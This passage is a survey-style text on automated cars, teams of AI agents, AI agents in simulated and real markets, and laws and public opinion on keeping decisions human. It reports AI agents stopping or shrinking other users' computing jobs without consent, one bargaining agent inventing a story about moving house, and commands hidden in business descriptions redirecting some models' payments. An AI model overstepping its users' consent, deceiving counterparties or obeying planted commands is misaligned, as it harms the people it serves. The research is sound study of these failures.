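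Other vehicles also rear-end Waymo's cars less often per mile than they rear-end human-driven cars. Automated cars may still cause some of these crashes by braking abruptly, which would lower the ratio without making the cars safer, but the lower rate means any such effect is too small to cancel the overall gain.

The companies' own descriptions of crashes are a less reliable guide to who hit whom than the recorded points of contact. Jang used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify the descriptions. The contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang attributes the errors to how operators word their reports, and calculated the ratio from the contact points instead.

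### Automated cars meeting each other

None of these figures shows whether automated cars do better with each other than with human drivers. Waymo sorts crashes by how the vehicles collided, and neither its categories nor Jang's crash types record whether the other vehicle was automated. A useful dataset would record this and count encounters of each kind, including the great majority that end safely. Even then, there would be few crashes between automated cars to study. If 2% of the vehicles that Waymo's cars encountered were automated and carried the same risk as human-driven ones, only about two of the 88 front-to-rear injury crashes would involve another automated car.

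Crash data also miss cars that stop without being hit. Driverless Waymo taxis stopped in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. Waymo's crash figures include a stopped taxi if another vehicle hits it, but not if it only blocks the road. These stoppages don't prove that automated cars cope badly with each other, because a taxi can get stuck at a dark traffic light even when every other driver is human. To find out whether other automated cars contributed, investigators would need to know what each taxi was waiting for.

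In an early version of the reservation system, simulated cars eventually brought each other to a standstill in heavy traffic. A car that slowed down while waiting for a reservation had to cross at the same low speed, which kept its squares occupied for longer and slowed the next car even more. Dresner and Stone fixed this by letting cars accelerate as they crossed. In another failure, cars further back reserved space that the front car needed, although they couldn't move until it did. The program now usually refuses requests from cars further back until the front car has its reservation.

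Automated cars can thus coordinate in ways that human drivers cannot take part in, at least in simulation, and Waymo's cars crash less than the average human driver in ordinary traffic. The simulated intersection works best without human drivers, but a city can benefit from replacing some of its human drivers long before it could remove its traffic lights.

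## Teams of AI agents with no people in them

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, teams of AI agents built on language models often did worse than a single copy working alone. This is surprising, since the agents all write in ordinary language and a team often consists of copies of one model. That seems to give them an advantage similar to that of the automated cars in the simulated intersection, which could cross together because they all used the same messages. Self-play agents also did very well with copies of themselves.

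### When several agents beat one

A team usually uses more computing than one agent, so a fair test gives both the same computing budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran such a test with nine models of the time and six kinds of task. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that worked separately and pooled their answers, agents that debated, agents under a lead agent, and agents that had a lead but could also message each other.

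| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Crafting items in a game | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

Whether the task could be split mattered most. In financial analysis, one agent could study a company's filings while another read the news and a third looked at its operations. In the crafting game, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the item in three turns. A team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, then used much of its budget on messages about these steps.

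Kim and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb, which is that extra agents help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurt when it succeeds more often. In their statistical model, the benefit of adding agents depends on

0.040 − 0.236z,

where z is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. This is zero at z = 0.17, which corresponds to about 45%. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would gain or lose in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. But the 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the data do not fix the threshold at all precisely. The office tasks are also an exception, since the best team gained slightly although single agents already succeeded 62.9% of the time.

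They also estimate from the agents' logs that errors multiply 17.2 times when agents work separately and 4.4 times under a lead agent. These numbers describe the extra work caused by mistakes, not the increase in failed tasks. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, from 53.4% with one agent to 63.0% with agents working separately.

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the 45% rule in customer service with simulated customers. Their team had one agent to plan and talk to the customer, one to use the database and one to advise on company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it scored an average of 28 percentage points lower. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, it scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a budget limit, the team at best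 matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes).

This team had a serious design fault, however. The planning agent never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and when it ordered changes to records, the database agent departed from the order about three-quarters of the time. A better-built team might have lost by less. Still, the result fits *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), in which one agent matched or beat five kinds of team on questions that take several steps to answer, when both had the same limit on thinking. The exception was when the researchers made it harder for the single agent to use the information it was given.

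Teams look better when they can use more computing. In *Agensh* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.6 had six hours to reproduce complex software. The share of tests their programs passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with 8, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. All had the same time limit, but 128 agents can do far more computing in that time than one can. The extra computing might be worth paying for if someone has a deadline and plenty of money.

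In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) examined where extra spending helps most. Their agents had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. Teams did better than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. A lead agent that delegated only the planning, then wrote and checked the code itself, did as well as one that delegated every stage, at half the cost. Beyond four workers, extra coders mostly split the program into more files for the lead to fit together. On another benchmark, which supplied the program's layout, delegating the coding worked best. The best division of labour therefore depends on which stage is hardest, even among coding tasks.

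### When no agent checks the whole

A team can also make different choices than its members would make alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single Claude agents and teams of nine to build software whose safety and business goals conflicted.

In one task, the agents decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would cost at least $1,445 per patient ((27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100), so the agents could not meet both goals. In the other task, the agents recommended 50 out of 90 news articles and were supposed to avoid misinformation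 while attracting many views. The most popular articles were mostly misinformation.

In each team, a manager agent divided the job into eight parts and gave each to a coder agent. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows the team's score minus the single agent's, in percentage points.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
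|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from the team's results on a different task.

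Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in an emergency may each leave helping to someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it was doing harm, and try to fix it. Coders tended to stay within their own part of the job, even when they saw a problem that a single agent would have dealt with.

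To measure how much this mattered, the researchers had another model read the logs and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered harm or attempted a fix. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on average. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the gap by 84%, to 3.9 points. On the news task, it reduced the gap by only 16%, which could be due to chance. The 84% reduction doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers randomly assigned the arrangements but not the behaviours. The model also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgments, although it had to quote evidence for them.

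The researchers then tried several remedies. The next table shows how many points each arrangement gained over the ordinary team, averaged across the models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

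The safety lead was a coder with authority to change any file. The document was a list of safety requirements that the manager wrote before dividing the work. Using both more than closed the gap on the sepsis task and closed about two-thirds of it on the news task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help on the sepsis task either. This makes sense if the problem is that each agent relies on another to act, since giving all eight the same duty doesn't change that.

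### One agent for each person

The agents in those teams had a common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams in which each agent served a different user and the users needed the same limited resource. It compared these teams with a single coordinator agent that served everyone.

| Shared resource | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
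| Overnight computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Calendar of a fully booked clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The scores for the computing budget and the code queue are percentages of the best possible result. The clinic scores are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs. In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator met that request about twice as often as the teams did.

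The causes differed between settings. In the computing-budget setting, many agents never did anything. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Although those users would probably object, the runs in which this happened usually scored higher.

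In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often identified a patient as urgent but booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. They did better when they could not message each other (81.0%) than when they could (69.5%), so more communication does not always help.

The personal assistant placing the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but the message had reached its working context before it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases. A software rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 45.5% when the researchers reran them unchanged.

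Simple instructions also helped in the clinic. When Paliskara and colleagues told agents to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to finish the booking before ending the call, the teams' scores rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, both higher than the coordinators scored without those instructions. The original gap therefore came at least partly from poor procedures, which a designer can change. But when users bring their own agents to a shared calendar, there may be no one designer who can set procedures for all of them.

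AI agents can work together poorly because they are alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine identical agents chose between two services without seeing each other's choices. Service A could complete six jobs and service B two. After a report that A had succeeded, all nine agents sometimes chose A, so only six jobs were completed and B sat idle. If each agent had instead chosen A at random with a probability of 81%, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average. To complete the maximum of eight, some agents had to choose B, but identical agents with the same instructions had no basis for deciding which ones should.

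### Agents that buy and sell

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents ordered from the agents of restaurants and building contractors. A customer's benefit was

value × fit − price,

where fit was 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 otherwise. When the search tool supplied the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. Three things went wrong in harder conditions.

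- **More choice led to worse purchases.** When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.
- **The first offer usually won.** Agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, which rewards businesses for replying fast rather than for price or quality.
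- **Some agents believed false claims and obeyed planted commands.** Commands hidden in a business's description often redirected every payment from GPT-4o and two small open models to that business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely.

These 2025 models differed in how well they resisted manipulation, which suggests that better models can avoid some of the faults. But all of them, including the strongest, preferred the first offer.

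In Anthropic's later *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods for 69 employees. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then bargained without further human input. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he owned, and one agent invented a story about moving house. But people rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

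Anthropic also ran copies of the market in which each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, on a median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. People rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Someone with a worse agent may therefore get worse prices without noticing. Telling agents to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

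### A preference for machine-written text

An agent that chooses between offers may also favour those written by AI. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had language models choose between products described by people and by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and did the same with scientific papers. The models mostly favoured the machine-written versions. Because the machine-written text might have been better, the researchers had people make the choices too. They interpret the models' preference as a possible bias against people in general, which could put human sellers and job applicants at a disadvantage when AI agents choose between them and their competitors.

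The preference does not seem to depend on a model recognising its own work. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, found that the models all prefer machine-written text but detected no extra preference for their own. A seller could therefore benefit from having any of these models write a description, whichever one the buyer uses. The original experiment used old models, and newer ones may write and choose differently.

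### Comparisons with people

*AI-AI Bias* is unusual in having people do the same task as the machines. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) comes close by comparing AI agents with people from a 2011 experiment that used the same rules. In these markets, sellers are experts who know more than their customers. About 50% to 60% of human sellers took part. Often nearly all the AI agents did, but their trade was concentrated on fewer sellers. The agents also sometimes kept trading when they would have earned more by staying out.

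*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a review of negotiation research, describes a study in which people and language models played the same bargaining games and reached similar outcomes by different processes.

The experiments on team size, software safety and shared resources had no human teams, and neither marketplace was tested with people bargaining for themselves. The experiments show that adding agents can make results worse than one agent's, which is enough for a company choosing between one agent and nine, but not that people would have done better. Psychologists found diffusion of responsibility in people long before anyone looked for it in AI, so sixteen human researchers sharing a computing budget might also wait for someone else to set priorities.

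These experiments also don't show whether an agent works better with another agent than with a person. Researchers could test this by replacing one of the clinic's agents with a human receptionist, changing nothing else, and measuring how well the remaining agents do.

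## Decisions that laws and public opinion reserve for people

Experiments can show whether people or machines do a task better, but people also keep tasks for themselves for reasons that performance scores don't measure. Many parents would not let a machine raise their child, however good its results were. Arguments for reserving a task often mix several reasons, which are useful to separate because better AI would remove some but not others.

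| Reason to keep a task human | Example | If AI becomes better at the task |
|---|---|---|
| People do it better | Reading a scan alongside earlier ones | The reason disappears |
| Someone must answer for the result | Sentencing a defendant | It remains, but an organisation may be able to answer |
| The person affected is owed a human judgement | Deciding who gets custody of a child | It remains |
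| The work has value for the worker or the recipient | Running a race, comforting a friend | It remains |
| People would lose the skill | Landing a plane when the autopilot fails | It grows stronger until nobody ever has to take over |

### The arguments and the replies to them

The claim that people do a task better is strongest when they have information the AI lacks. In the NHS evaluation of breast screening, for example, the arbitrators could often look at a woman's earlier scans, which the AI could not see. But people can lose such advantages, as they have lost several on the 1951 list, and a developer could give the AI the earlier scans too. A rule that reserves a task for people only because they perform it better should therefore specify what test result would end the rule.

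Responsibility does not depend on accuracy. A doctor who could lose a licence has a strong reason to be careful, and an injured patient can demand an explanation and compensation. An AI system has no licence to lose and no money to pay with. However, an organisation can answer for a decision that no individual made. Carmakers already pay for faulty brakes, and a screening programme could accept liability for the scans that no radiologist reads. The need for someone to answer is a reason to settle by law who must explain and pay, but it does not by itself require a person to make every decision.

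The best-known argument for leaving some decisions to people comes from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks, even if they can. He accepted that a computer might reach correct decisions in law or psychiatry, but said it would do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". A judge knows from experience what it is like to be afraid, ashamed or dependent on other people. Weizenbaum thought a machine without such experience would always be alien to human concerns.

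The part of this argument about ability looks weaker than it did in 1976, because ELIZA only rearranged a person's words, while current language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing about fear and shame. The moral part still holds, because a defendant may reasonably want to be judged by someone who could one day be on trial too. The strongest reply is that if an AI would send fewer innocent people to prison, relying on human judges would mean that some innocent people go to prison who would otherwise have stayed free.

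A right to a human decision, unlike a ban on automated ones, also lets people choose a machine instead. Most of the job applicants who had the choice in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment picked an AI interviewer over a human one. That preference may not apply to more serious matters such as custody hearings, but it suggests that some people would give up a human judgement if they could.

Some activities are valued because a person does them. Replacing sprinters with faster machines would not improve a 100-metre race, and a letter of condolence loses most of its worth if the sender had software write it. Workers can also value a task for the skill and pride involved. One objection is that a worker's enjoyment does not oblige customers to pay more or patients to accept worse care. Recipients who value human work can often choose it, as buyers of handmade furniture do, but workers usually have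 less choice because an employer decides which tools they use.

Bainbridge warned that operators may lose the skills they need to take over in an emergency. People who no longer do a task may also be unable to tell whether the AI is doing it well. This loss of skills is a reason for people to keep some of the work, but not all of it. Pilots practise rare failures in simulators, and a hospital could have its radiologists read a share of scans without AI. Some skills are also not worth the effort of keeping, and most people have decided that long division is one of them.

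### What current laws require

Lawmakers have protected human decisions in several ways, and few of the laws forbid automation outright.

**Article 22 of the GDPR.** The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, so a lender can't always avoid the rule by having an employee send the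 refusal.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting job applications and credit scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, a summary of the law. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits and, in the wording of the European Commission's *Article 14*, "remain aware" of automation bias. The article does not reserve the decision itself for a person, so an AI may score an exam as long as someone can monitor and overrule it.

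None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market when its rules take effect has to comply only if its developer significantly changes the design, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The regulation also weakened a duty to train staff. Companies must take measures to support employees' learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that employees understand it.

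**California's law on health insurance.** Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse, delay or reduce care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. An insurer may still use AI to process and approve requests, so the law does not protect it from mistaken automated approvals.

**Illinois's law on therapy.** Since August 2025, nobody in Illinois may offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork such as scheduling and notes, but not to hold therapeutic conversations or make treatment decisions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

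The Illinois law comes closest to Weizenbaum's position. A chatbot that helped patients more than the average therapist would still be illegal, and would remain so unless legislators changed the law. The main objection is that many people cannot find or afford a therapist, so for them the alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all. The law also probably leaves them free to confide in a general-purpose chatbot that is not marketed as therapy or supervised by a licensing board.

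### Green's case against human-oversight rules

Requiring a person to oversee an algorithm protects nobody if the person can't oversee it. Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that lawmakers have assumed without evidence that people can. Green collected 41 laws, bills, official guidelines and other documents on governments' use of algorithms, and found three approaches.

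| What the documents do | Number | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by a machine | 20 | A token human step is enough to escape the rule |
| Let a person overrule the algorithm | 14 | People often overrule good advice and follow bad advice |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | None defines it, and the usual ingredients, such as explanations, have not made people better overseers |

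In real decisions, police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States, by contrast, often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score. Whether judges should detain more people than an algorithm recommends depends partly on how one weighs liberty against risk, but that does not excuse the racial difference.

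Green also finds a contradiction in how courts have defended oversight. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. It upheld the sentence of the man who had objected, partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so a judge has no reason to consult a score that is not allowed to change any.

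The second part of the argument is that ineffective oversight does harm by reassuring the public about algorithms that governments should not be using and by moving the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, who had been careless but had not chosen the system. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

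Despite this evidence, people can sometimes oversee an algorithm effectively. Green cites one exception, in which child welfare workers in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The clinicians in the spinal X-ray study also settled most of their disagreements with an AI correctly, but they were already more accurate than that AI. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff who must check it, so the argument against relying on people to catch errors gets stronger as AI improves.

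Defenders of oversight can reply that **better design** would help. For example, people can record their own judgement before they see the algorithm's, or find out later which of their decisions were right. Green accepts that such measures could help and calls how much an open question, but doubts that they can solve the problem, since training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. The later trials with doctors support both sides. Training did not stop wrong advice from misleading doctors in Pakistan, though a warning attached to each recommendation helped. Article 14 therefore looks weak, because people can be aware of automation bias and still be swayed by it.

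Another defence of human oversight is accountability, since even an overseer who misses errors gives the public someone to hold responsible. But responsibility is useful when it falls on someone who could have prevented the harm, and in the Detroit case it should have extended to the people who bought the system and set the rules for its use.

Green's evidence does the least damage to the defence based on the **right to be heard**. Someone who missed a benefits appointment because a child was in hospital needs an official who can listen and make an exception, and the algorithm may have no field for that information. The official does not have to predict better than the algorithm. Green cites Binns (2020), who argues that justice in individual cases requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context, but also Huq (2020), who argues against a general right to a human decision.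 In experiments, however, people who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to everything else, often without noticing. An official could avoid some of this by hearing the person before looking at the score. A right that people have to claim after the decision also helps only those who know about it and have time to claim it.

Green would make institutions responsible for justifying their use of algorithms, rather than trusting individual overseers to catch errors. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the task and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the explanation, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. Officials who do not trust an algorithm enough to use it without a human check should not be reassured by an unproven check. The proposal is stricter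 than any of the laws above, but it has a gap, because people could continue to make the decisions alone without any evidence that this works. If they make more mistakes than the algorithm would, delaying its use for review leads to avoidable mistakes. Requiring the same evidence for both arrangements would close the gap.

### Which jobs the public would automate

Surveys can show how much opposition to automation would remain if AI worked well. In *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley (2025) surveyed Americans about 940 occupations. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, each of the 2,357 participants rated about ten occupations twice, once with AI as it was and once with an imagined AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost.

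Participants supported automating 30% of the occupations with the AI of the time and 58% with the imagined AI. They opposed automating a further 12% however good the AI was, because they found it morally repugnant. The table gives some of the highest and lowest repugnance scores, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| High scores | Score | Low scores | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
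| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

Only about 25 people rated each occupation, so small differences between scores mean little. But the occupations at the top of the list fit the reasons that do not depend on how well AI performs. Judges owe people a hearing; clergy, childcare workers and therapists offer a relationship; and a race without human athletes has no point. The list also suggests that Illinois's legislators were close to public opinion when they chose to reserve therapy for people.

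Friis and Riley conclude that for most occupations, resistance comes from doubts about AI's performance, but their figures support a weaker claim. For 70% of occupations, the public did not initially support automation. The promise of better, cheaper AI won support for automating 40% of these, or 28% of all occupations. Another 12% of all occupations were off-limits. In the remaining 30%, the largest group, the promise of better AI was not enough to win support, but automation was not taboo either. Some participants may not have believed the promise, in which case real improvements could still persuade them. Others may have been thinking of the people who would lose their jobs.

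People who object to AI on moral grounds seem hard to persuade with evidence of its benefits. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said they would not change their view even if it proved beneficial. They were predicting their own views, however, and people may feel differently once a technology is familiar.

Relying on public opinion would also protect jobs unevenly. File clerks, for example, may need protection more than judges do, but they get the least sympathy in this survey. The occupations that people most want to keep human tend to pay more and employ more White people and more women. Friis and Riley warn that resistance to automating these jobs could therefore widen economic and racial inequality, while partly reducing inequality between men and women.

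### What workers want to keep

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers rated how much they would want an AI to completely take over each of 844 computer-based tasks, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Before answering, they considered how much they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their job.

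The average rating was above 3 ("moderately") for 46.1% of tasks. It reached 4 ("a lot") for only 7.1%, so there were few tasks that workers were eager to give up. In 69% of the responses that favoured automation at least moderately, workers said it would free their time for more valuable work. In the arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks scored above 3. Workers there wanted help with tedious steps and project management but wanted to create the content themselves.

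These wishes correlated only weakly with enjoyment (−0.28) and with fear of losing the job (−0.22). Among the 28% of workers who voiced worries about AI, 45% did not trust it to be accurate or reliable, 23% feared replacement, and 16% thought it lacked human qualities. Better AI could remove the most common worry, and AI has improved a great deal since the survey.

Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts judge the same tasks. On 47.5% of them, workers favoured more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. The survey asked workers how much collaboration with the AI "would be needed" to do the task effectively, so their answers may reflect a belief about AI's limits as much as a wish to stay involved, though the researchers treat the gap as a difference between what workers want and what the technology needs. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often chose an equal partnership,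 which the researchers' scale defines as doing better than either partner alone. The pooled experiments on human-AI teams suggest that many of these partnerships would not do that.

If workers mostly want to hand over dull tasks, it matters which tasks AI is suited to. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 202 workers rate 171 tasks on 33 questions about meaning, and used GPT-4o to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks. They then compared tasks that AI is likely to do or speed up, judging by patents, with tasks it is less likely to affect. In both sets of ratings, the tasks AI is likely to do or speed up were more strongly associated with happiness and with freedom in how to do the work. The tasks it is less likely to affect involved more emotional awareness, in-person contact and relationship building.

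The main result about creativity is less certain. GPT-4o's ratings linked the tasks most open to AI with new ideas, but the workers' own ratings did not. The differences may also be small, since the researchers counted differences as small as a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Patents also don't show whether employers will buy an invention or how workers will use it. For example, a designer whose software suggests ten layouts may enjoy the job less, or may enjoy choosing among them.

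There is little sign that the market responds to workers' preferences. Shao and colleagues matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks in their survey. On average, about as many companies matched a task that workers wanted to keep as one they wanted to lose. The start-ups seem to ignore workers' wishes rather than oppose them, which makes sense if employers are the customers.

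AI can do part of a task without taking away what workers value in it. Ranjit and colleagues suggest that software should let people mark the stages they want to do themselves, and ask them for a rough idea or sketch before offering its own. An employer would lose little by this when the worker's version is about as good as the AI's. When the AI's is much better or cheaper, the employer has to decide how much quality or money to give up for the worker's satisfaction, and none of the laws described here gives the worker a say in that decision.
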